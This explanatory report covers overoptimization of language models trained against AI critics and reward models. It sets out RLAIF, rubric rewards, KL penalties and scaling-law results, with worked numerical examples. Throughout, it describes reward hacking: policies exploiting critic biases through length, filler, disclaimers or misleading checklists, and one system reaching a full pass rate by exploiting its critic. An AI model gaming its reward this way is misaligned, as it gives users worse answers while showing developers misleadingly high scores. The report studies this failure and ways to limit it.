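# Overoptimization of language models against AI critics

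## What is an AI critic, and how does it train a model?

Overoptimization is a stage in the training of a language model at which the model's score keeps rising while its answers get worse. It can happen whenever the score stands in for something harder to measure, such as how useful an answer is to the person who asked. For some years the score came mostly from human judgments, but developers now often use another language model to grade the answers. Researchers call the grading model a judge, a verifier, a grader or a feedback model; this report calls it a critic. A model that trains for too long against a critic tends to give answers that are longer, padded with disclaimers or full of stock phrases, and the critic still scores them highly.

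### Policies and rewards

Given a piece of text, called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It produces an answer by drawing one word at a time, so each complete answer has a probability too. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the idea with a thermostat. The action is to switch the heater on or off, the policy is the rule that chooses between them at each temperature, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the heater goes on and off at random, but over many attempts the choices that brought reward come to dominate.

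When the policy is a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature reading and the whole answer counts as one action. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, has the policy produce several answers, obtains a reward for each, and adjusts the model so that answers with a good reward become more probable and answers with a poor one less. Then it does the same again, often thousands of times. Written out, the aim is

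$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

or, in words: find the policy π whose answers y, to prompts x from the dataset D, earn the highest average score s. Good answers come into this only through s. The reward also covers the answer as a whole, so an update that favours a well-scored answer favours its filler along with its substance.

A program can check a sum or a piece of code and supply the reward, but it can't do this for a letter of condolence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles such tasks by asking raters to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices. The reward model takes any prompt and answer and returns a number. It scores the answers during training because no team of raters could keep up.

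### Why developers replaced the raters

Lambert puts the cost of a single human judgment in 2026 at around a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a judgment from a model such as GPT-4o. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had other reasons for using AI judgments in *Constitutional AI*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that gave the newer method its name. They wanted to find out whether AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, including ones that may come to outperform their supervisors. They also wanted training goals that a person could read. Tens of thousands of preference labels, even public ones, reveal little about what a model is being trained to do, because nobody can take in their combined effect. A short list of principles in plain English is easier to inspect, and changing the goal takes a new sentence rather than a new round of labelling. The paper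 calls this list a constitution, and the use of AI judgments reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Random errors by many raters partly cancel out when a reward model learns from all of them, but if a critic is biased the same way every time, more of its labels only reinforce the bias. The rule is only approximate, and human raters also share some biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

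### Comparing pairs of answers

Critics supply rewards in three common ways, and the same example can illustrate all three. The prompt is "Should I keep bread in the fridge?" The short answer reads, "No. Bread goes stale faster there, because the cold makes its starch recrystallise more quickly." The long answer reads, "Great question! Every kitchen is different. In general bread goes stale faster in the fridge, so you may want to freeze it instead. Do consult an expert if you are unsure." The critic's numbers below are invented.

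In the oldest of these arrangements the critic does what the human raters did. Constitutional AI begins with a preparatory stage, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of the principles and then trains on the rewritten versions. Reinforcement learning comes next, and here the critic enters:

1. The prepared model produces two answers to a prompt.
2. A program sets them out as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question, together with a principle that it draws at random from a list of 16. One principle asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be likelier to give.
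3. The critic assigns a probability to each option as the next piece of text. The program rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one, and they become the label for that pair.
4. The developers fit a reward model to the labels.
5. The policy trains against the reward model. The critic itself has no further part in the process.

Say the critic gives the short answer about bread 0.7 and the long one 0.3. The usual reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, links such preferences to scores r through the formula

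$$P(\text{short preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{short}}-r_{\text{long}})}}$$

A gap of about 0.85 between the two scores gives 0.7, so fitting pushes the scores towards that gap. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the label as well as scores of 2.85 and 2.

Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. They fitted one reward model to the mixture of 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a paper from Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used AI labels for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They showed the critic every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results, because a critic's choice can depend on which answer comes first.

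### Scoring each answer directly

A reward model learns from answers that the policy produced before the policy's training began. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers increasingly unlike those it learned from. Lee and colleagues describe such a reward model as "stale". One remedy is to fit a new reward model periodically, but this takes time. Their alternative, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model and has the critic score every answer during training.

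The critic is instructed to give a rating from 1 to 10. The program multiplies each possible rating by the probability the critic assigns to it and adds up the results, rather than taking the most likely rating. If the critic assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8 for the short answer, the score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Finally, the program rescales scores to the range from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes about 0.36, and a long answer with a score of 5.5 becomes 0.

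Here the policy trains directly against the critic rather than against a smaller model trained to copy its judgments. This removes what Lee and colleagues call staleness, but the critic may still grade unfamiliar answers poorly.

### Marking a rubric

When a critic rates an answer out of ten, it has to decide what makes an answer good. A rubric settles most of that in advance by listing weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and the critic marks each one as met or not met. Another language model often writes the rubric. Lambert reprints instructions for writing science rubrics that call for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights up to 5 for essential points and negative weights for common mistakes.

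For the bread question a rubric might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that bread goes stale faster in the fridge | 5 | met | met |
| Explains the cause | 3 | met | not met |
| Suggests freezing bread for longer storage | 2 | not met | met |
| Contains remarks that would fit any question | −2 | not met | met |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such marks into a reward as follows. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion k, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the critic marks it as met and 0 if not. Then

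$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer gets credit for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids. Dividing by the total of the weights, ignoring minus signs, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weights in the table total 12. The short answer gets 5 + 3 for what it contains and 2 for avoiding the filler, so R = 10/12, or 0.83. The long answer gets 5 + 2 and nothing for the last line, so R = 7/12, or 0.58. If these were the only two answers in the batch, their average would be 0.71, and a method that compares each answer with the average would make the short one more probable and the long one less probable.

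Other versions calculate the reward slightly differently. *EvoRubrics* (2026) adds up the weights of all the criteria that an answer meets, including negative ones, before rescaling. That gives 8 and 5 here, the same gap of 3 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives all criteria equal weight, so the reward is the fraction that the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) varies the method more, trying both a critic that marks the criteria one at a time and one that reads the whole rubric and returns a single score. With a single score, the critic again determines how much each criterion matters, and the method is close to direct scoring with better instructions.

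### When the score and the quality part

In every arrangement, the policy trains to raise a proxy reward, a number that stands in for true quality. True quality is whatever the developers want from an answer, such as being correct, useful and no longer than necessary. Nothing measures true quality directly, so experiments approximate it with human raters, a panel of stronger models, or a fixed "gold" model whose scores the experimenters treat as the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three leading models from different developers, which they call a stronger reference and not ground truth.

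They also distinguish two ways in which a rubric reward can go wrong. In the first, the critic misapplies a sound rubric. In the bread example, it might mistake the remark that a fridge is not a freezer for a suggestion to freeze the bread. In the second, the rubric itself is flawed. Suppose an answer meets every positive criterion, contains no filler, and adds that refrigerated bread is poisonous. Even a flawless critic would have to give it 1.0, because the rubric has no criterion for false statements. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by exploiting errors like these instead of doing the task better. This requires no cunning, because if a mistaken remark happens to earn credit, the next update makes similar remarks more likely.

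How much such errors matter depends on how far training goes. Optimization pressure is the extent to which training has moved the policy towards high-scoring answers. Researchers often measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how different two probability distributions are. With P for the trained policy and Q for the model it started from,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

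where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Imagine that only the two answers about bread exist, and that the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training raises the short one to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Had the starting model given the short answer only 0.01, the same rise to 0.9 would cost about 3.8. The measure grows fastest, in other words, when a policy comes to favour answers that the original model hardly ever gave. Many training set-ups therefore subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, to hold the policy near its starting point.

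Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure without training the model. The model produces n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever raises the score.

Overoptimization is the stage at which further training still raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. Bai and colleagues observed it when they trained their constitutional models for too long. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may score higher on new prompts too, because the flaw is in what the score measures. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

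The law applies to human feedback as much as to critics, and it isn't obvious which fares worse. A critic is consistent and cheap enough to score every answer, which might leave a policy fewer accidental errors to exploit. But its biases are just as consistent, and under direct scoring they affect the policy at every training step. Lee and colleagues compared finished policies trained on the two kinds of feedback. Their comparison doesn't show whether, when training continues well past the usual stopping point, a policy drifts more or less with a critic than with a reward model that learned from people.

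A critic might almost always tell good answers from bad ones among those that people and models ordinarily write, and still give high scores to odd answers that appear only under heavy optimization pressure. So when a model trained on a list of sensible principles ends up reciting disclaimers, it is unclear how much this shows about the critic's understanding of those principles.

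## Why does more training against an imperfect critic eventually make answers worse?

When a critic scores an answer, part of the score reflects how good the answer is and the rest is error. Some of the error is random and some of it repeats. If q(y) is the true quality of an answer y, the score is

$$s(y)=q(y)+\text{bias}(y)+\text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that repeats every time the critic scores the same answer, such as extra credit for a confident tone. Noise is the error that changes from one scoring to the next and averages zero. Training uses only the total score, but bias and noise affect the policy very differently as optimization pressure grows.

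### Noise and bias

Noise makes some answers score higher than they deserve, but it doesn't by itself make answers worse. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers and the noise in their scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a program keeps the highest-scoring of 10 answers, the winner's score is on average 2.2 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.1 above the mean. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Half of each gain in score is luck, because an answer is more likely to win if the noise happened to favour it, but quality still rises as the program chooses from more answers.

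Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general version. When quality and noise are independent and normal,

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[q]+(s-\mathbb{E}[s])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

The expected quality of an answer rises linearly with its score. More noise makes the slope flatter but never negative. Quality did fall in the paper's experiments, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

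Noise does even less harm in reinforcement learning if it varies independently each time an answer is scored, because the updates from lucky and unlucky scores roughly cancel. But random errors in the labels used to train a reward model can become bias in the reward. If a rater clicks the wrong option and the reward model learns from that click, it will repeat the mistake every time it scores a similar answer.

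A critic's bias can harm training only if it differs between answers, because only the gaps between scores affect training. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Suppose that in every comparison a reward model learned from, the longer answer was better. The model may then score length itself. Training on this score improves the policy's answers while they are too short, but past a certain length the same bias keeps rewarding extra words that add nothing.

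### Three answers

The question about keeping bread in the fridge, with new invented numbers, can illustrate the whole process. The policy can give the short answer, the long answer with filler, or, very rarely, a food-safety checklist full of headings and warnings that never clearly answers the question. The critic's scores have no noise, so all of its error is bias.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score | Bias |
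|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Long | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Checklist | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

This critic is quite good by the usual test, picking the better answer in about 92% of all pairs of different answers. When the starting policy produces two different answers, they are nearly always the short one and the long one, and the critic ranks those correctly.

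We apply pressure by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{b\,s}$, where s is the score and b sets the strength of the pressure, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that this rule, called exponential tilting, is the exact solution when training maximises the average score minus a KL penalty with weight 1/b. A weaker penalty means a larger b.

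At b = 10 the multipliers are $e^{6.2}$ = 493, $e^{4.8}$ = 122 and $e^{6.4}$ = 602. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 241.4, 59.5 and 12.0, which add up to 313.0. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities: 0.771, 0.190 and 0.038. Then

- mean quality = 0.771 × 0.9 + 0.190 × 0.6 + 0.038 × 0.4 = 0.82
- mean score = 0.771 × 0.62 + 0.190 × 0.48 + 0.038 × 0.64 = 0.594

At b = 100 the multipliers are enormous, so it is easier to divide them all by the short answer's multiplier. This gives 1 for the short answer, $e^{-14}$ (almost 0) for the long one and $e^{2}$ = 7.39 for the checklist. The products are 0.49, about 0 and 0.148, which add up to 0.638. The short answer's probability is now 0.768 and the checklist's is 0.232, so mean quality is 0.691 + 0.093 = 0.78. The remaining values are calculated the same way.

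| b | Short | Long | Checklist | Mean quality | Mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.74 | 0.552 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.594 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.85 | 0.622 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.78 | 0.625 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.55 | 0.634 | 2.30 |

Mean quality peaks at about 0.86 when b is just under 30. With unlimited pressure, the policy would always give the checklist, and mean quality would fall to 0.4, well below where it started.

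The improvement comes early because the critic scores the short answer 0.14 above the long one, so each increase of 5 in b halves the odds of the long answer against the short one. The critic scores the checklist only 0.02 above the short answer, so the checklist's odds against the short answer take an increase of about 35 to double. The checklist also starts out 24.5 times less likely than the short answer, and the two don't become equally likely until b reaches 160. The long answer has disappeared well before then, so further training only replaces the short answer with the checklist.

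As b increases, mean quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and score among the answers the policy currently gives. At the start, most of the variation is between short and long answers, where the better answer has the higher score, so quality rises. Once the policy has almost stopped giving the long answer, the better of the remaining answers has the lower score, so quality falls. The mean score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the score, which is never negative. The score therefore rises throughout, and a developer who watches only the score cannot see that quality has peaked. Between b = 50 and b = 200, the mean score rises by 0.012 while mean quality drops by 0.30.

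A real policy has too many possible answers for anyone to list the ones a critic overrates. But quality still falls under the same two conditions: some poor answers score higher than the good ones, and they are rare enough at the start to have little effect on early updates. Gans gets a similar result by treating the reward as a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature. As the KL penalty shrinks, the spurious feature can come to dominate the choice of answers.

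### The measured curves

Measuring this in a real model takes a lot of human work, because people have to judge quality at every stage. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without human raters, they could track both proxy and gold scores far past the point where a developer would normally stop.

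The gold score rose and then fell, as in the example. To describe the curves the paper uses the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning the gold score R followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into loss. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

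The formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from a theory, and the one for reinforcement learning breaks down near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10. They attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike any the proxy learned from, and they interpret α as a measure of how much of the optimization pressure goes into noise.

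Larger proxies reduced overoptimization. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fit every size. More labels also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data raised gold scores and reduced their decline, but α and β didn't follow a clear trend.

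Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are little evidence for a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

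KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. Plots of gold score against proxy score looked much more alike for the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, average true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, for best-of-n and two related methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and fall in ordinary best-of-n sampling. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that in robot control, as n grows, the selected candidate is more often one whose score was too high.

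### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) offers a way to check whether overoptimization comes only from repeatedly querying a flawed reward model, because it doesn't use one. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of the KL constraint. As their measure of true quality, they used the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

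With all three methods, answer quality rose and then fell. When the constraint was loose, quality peaked after the policy had seen only a quarter of the data, then declined over the rest of the first pass. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these curves well, although a simple quadratic in d fit them about equally well.

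Length was an obvious possible cause of the decline, because DPO is known to produce longer answers as training goes on. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length in the objective. The correction changed which KL divergences gave good results, but quality still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been steeper. So length was only one of the errors that training could exploit. The researchers also found that small models, and models under a tight KL constraint, relied more heavily on length.

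DPO doesn't use a reward model, but it can still over-optimize, partly because its preference pairs provide little information about answers outside them. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the second to the first. Any policy that makes those two answers equally probable satisfies DPO's objective, whether it gives each a probability of 0.5 or gives almost all the probability to the third answer, which doesn't appear in the data. In a small simulation, they found that probability did move to answers missing from the data.

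GPT-4 is also a critic, so the curves show quality as one strong language model judges it and would not reflect any fault that GPT-4 fails to penalise.

### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how far a developer can safely go with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose an answer. In their model the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all the answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the most that any policy can gain over the starting one is roughly

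$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

The two terms in the minimum reflect limits from the KL divergence and from the data. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. The best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the gain from picking among $e^K$ answers grows like $\sqrt{K}$. The data impose a similar limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give the policy no information about the rest.

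A developer should let K grow with log(pM). With less optimization pressure, some of the information in the labels goes unused, and with more, the policy moves beyond what the labels can support. More labels raise the ceiling slowly. If p is 1, a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They fitted each proxy to M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score it could reach with best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. There were no statistical grounds for choosing between the first two. Results from the larger proxies fit the square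 root of log M better. The pattern also held when the researchers made the labels so noisy that a third of them changed.

This puts the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues could only describe loosely, into a formula. The formula covers only the height of the peak, so the earlier curves are still needed to describe the descent after it. In the theoretical model, quality doesn't have to fall after the peak. If the proxy scores each answer at exactly the quality one should expect given the comparisons, then any policy's average quality equals its average score, and more pressure can't make answers worse. An unfamiliar answer would get an average score. The checklist in the example is harmful because the critic gives it 0.64 instead of 0.4. Real reward models don't reliably mark down unfamiliar answers, which is why curves measured on them bend down.

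The experiments used best-of-n and exponential tilting over a fixed pool of answers instead of ordinary training. They used no reinforcement learning or human labels.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Many developers rely on a KL penalty to prevent this, and in the three-answer example a penalty with a weight of about 1/30 would stop the policy near the peak. But the penalty depends on how rarely the starting model gives an answer, regardless of the answer's quality. It would slow a move towards an excellent but equally rare answer just as much as a move towards the checklist. The correct weight also depends on the quality column, which a developer doesn't have.

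Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the gold score settle earlier but did not raise it at any given KL divergence. They compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early, and caution that the result could depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a penalty can guarantee a good outcome. It models the reward as true quality plus an error and considers how often the error is extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with the sizes of financial gains and losses. It is light-tailed if they become rare at least as fast as some exponential curve, as with the normal distribution.

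Suppose a policy learns to give answers that the critic overrates by more than $t$ once in every $t$ answers, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about 1 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends on how likely the starting model was to give such answers. That probability is $1/t^3$ in the middle column below (a heavy tail) and $e^{-t}$ in the last column (a light tail).

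| t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that exploits more extreme errors can reach the same average reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have arbitrarily high reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true quality than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Training won't necessarily find these policies, and the researchers think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large.

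If the error is light-tailed and also independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. On ordinary text from a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with extremely high scores, but a policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain only a few hundredths of a point at a KL divergence of about 13.

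If the error were light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured shouldn't happen. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the error probably isn't independent of quality, and they give an example in which a simple dependence is enough to cause a decline. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, get an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers get no error. The scores are right on average at every level of quality. But only about one answer in a billion has a true quality above 6, while a mediocre answer needs an error of only 5 to 7 to score above 6, which happens between once in 160 and once in 4,300 times. Nearly all the top scores therefore go to mediocre answers, and average quality falls back to 0 as the selection gets stricter.

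So a KL penalty can fail either because the critic's error has a heavy tail or because the error is largest on answers that aren't good. The three-answer example fails in the second way, because the critic's largest positive error is on the worst answer.

### From reward models to AI critics

The arithmetic of tilting is the same whether the score comes from a reward model fitted to human choices or from a language model reading a rubric, because it needs only a starting policy and a score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two as the same kind of target, and points out that the policy picks up the critic's blind spots. The theorems about tails apply to AI critics too. A rating from 1 to 10, or a rubric reward between 0 and 1, has a limited range, so its error can't have a heavy tail and catastrophic Goodhart can't occur.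 Ordinary overoptimization still can, as in the example, where every score also lies between 0 and 1. Limiting the range may also cause harm. Kwa and colleagues mention that a trading program would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward counted every loss beyond a certain size the same.

When a critic scores answers directly using the probability-weighted ratings of Lee and colleagues, the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score each time. The scores therefore have no noise, and any error in them is bias in the sense used here.

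In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, one model labels pairs of answers and a smaller model learns to copy its choices. Constitutional AI has the same structure, with the critic as the labeller, so the measured curves apply to it fairly directly. But the curves measure only the loss from copying the critic imperfectly. They leave out the critic's own mistakes, because the experiments treat the labeller's choices as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since the labels may differ from what people actually want, which is a further source of overoptimization.

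When a critic scores the policy's answers directly, no reward model is trained to copy its judgments. This removes the loss Gao and colleagues measured, which came from imperfect copying, and leaves only the loss from the critic's own errors, which they didn't measure. Their findings on reward model size and data then have no obvious counterpart. A critic that works from written instructions hasn't learned from M comparisons, so the September 2026 formula gives no budget for it. It has also read far more varied text than a reward model fitted to one policy's answers, so fewer answers may be unfamiliar to it, and answer quality could peak after much more optimization. Experiments on fitted reward models can't settle whether it does.

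Evidence on language models as critics is more recent and less systematic. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies policies trained on the verdicts of critics that have no reference answer, and reports that the reward is corrupted in some conditions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a contract-analysis system that reached a 100% pass rate by exploiting its critic, compared with 68.1% without the exploit. That test had only 47 cases and no controlled comparison between methods. It shows that a critic's score can stop reflecting performance on the task, but not how much optimization pressure it takes for this to begin or how steep the decline is.

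## How do outputs change as training against a critic goes on?

When quality falls, answers get longer, fill up with warnings and reassurances, repeat the same phrases or, in extreme cases, stop addressing the question. The habits a policy picks up depend on what its critic overrates. The evidence is strongest for length, which is easy to measure.

### Longer answers

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write instructions for practical tasks, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker or selling a share in a jointly owned flat. They collected about 351,000 sets of instructions from web pages as references. Their critic receives the goal, the materials, the reference steps and the policy's steps, and decides whether the policy's steps contain a critical failure, meaning a gap, contradiction or vagueness bad enough to stop someone from reaching the goal.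 The reward is 1 if there is no such failure and 0 otherwise.

The critic is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5. On 200 sets of instructions that three people had also marked, it agreed with the majority verdict 80.5% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5. The annotators agreed with one another 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so the critic is respectable by the usual test.

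The prompt specifies a fixed number of steps with one concise sentence each, which leaves little room for padding. Even so, two of Alibaba's Qwen models learned to write much longer answers in preliminary runs that had no reward for keeping to the reference length. In the table below, the score is the percentage of 7,000 test tasks on which the critic found no critical failure, and a token is a word or a piece of a word.

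| Policy | Length reward | Score | Average tokens | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | yes | 43.5 | 98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | no | 54.4 | 130 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | yes | 48.6 | 97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | no | 67.0 | 149 | 1.53 |

Before training, the two models scored 30.3 and 38.5. Leaving out the length reward nearly doubled the smaller model's gain and nearly tripled the larger one's. If the scores were right, a model with 8 billion parameters would have nearly matched GPT-5, which scores 68.0 on the same test, and beaten Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 64.3. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra points to length.

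The critic's bias toward longer answers is visible in the output of models that never trained against it. Across seven such models, each extra percentage point of length, relative to the reference, multiplied the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) by an estimated 1.015, holding constant the topic, the number of steps and the number of materials. This compounds, so an answer 33 points longer would have 1.015³³ ≈ 1.6 times the odds of passing, and one 53 points longer would have 2.2 times.

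These are the differences in length between the runs with and without the length reward, so the scores in the table can be compared with the estimate. The odds went from 43.5/56.5 to 54.4/45.6 for the smaller model, a factor of 1.5, and from 48.6/51.4 to 67.0/33.0 for the larger one, a factor of 2.1. The comparison is rough, since it extends a pattern among ordinary answers to unusually long ones. Still, the critic's original bias is about the right size to account for the policies' entire gain from writing more.

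It is harder to say how much of that gain was false. Many failures in this task are missing times, quantities or temperatures, and a step that supplies them is both longer and better, so some of the long answers' extra points may be real. The estimate can't separate a bias towards length from proper credit for completeness. Scores from other critics would help, but the researchers obtained them only for the runs with the length reward. In those runs, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed most of the improvement. For the smaller Qwen model, both gave a gain of about 9 points where the training critic gave 13, so nearly a third of the gain disappeared even with length under control.

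The length reward works as follows. Let r be the length of an answer divided by the length of the reference. Then

$$R_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |r-1|\le 0.2\\[4pt] \exp\!\left(-5\cdot\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training program adds a length reward to the critic's verdict and a third reward for numbering the steps correctly. An answer within 20% of the reference length gets the full point. The length reward falls to 0.42 when the answer is 1.34 times the reference length, and to 0.13 at 1.53 times. Because the critic's verdict is worth at most 1, an answer at 1.53 times the reference length would earn more total reward on average only if the extra words raised its chance of passing by more than 87 percentage points. Three policies trained with this reward ended up within 6% of the reference length on average.

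The remedy depends on a reference of the right length. Web pages provide one for a recipe, but there is no agreed length for career advice or an answer about bread.

Length is probably the easiest of a critic's biases for training to exploit, because the starting policy already gives answers of many lengths. Slightly longer answers appear in every batch, so if they score slightly better, the first update already favours them. By contrast, the misleading food-safety checklist in the three-answer example was rare, so early updates hardly affected it. Many scoring methods also reward what an answer contains without penalising superfluous content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training a critic to write critiques like those of human annotators. The researchers considered rewarding recall, the share of the human's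 points that the model also makes, but a critique that lists every conceivable objection has perfect recall. They chose F1, which also counts superfluous points against the model, partly because recall tends to cause reward hacking.

### Hedging, in both directions

Hedging means qualifying an answer with doubts, warnings or advice to ask someone else. Training against a critic can increase or reduce it, depending on how the critic scores it.

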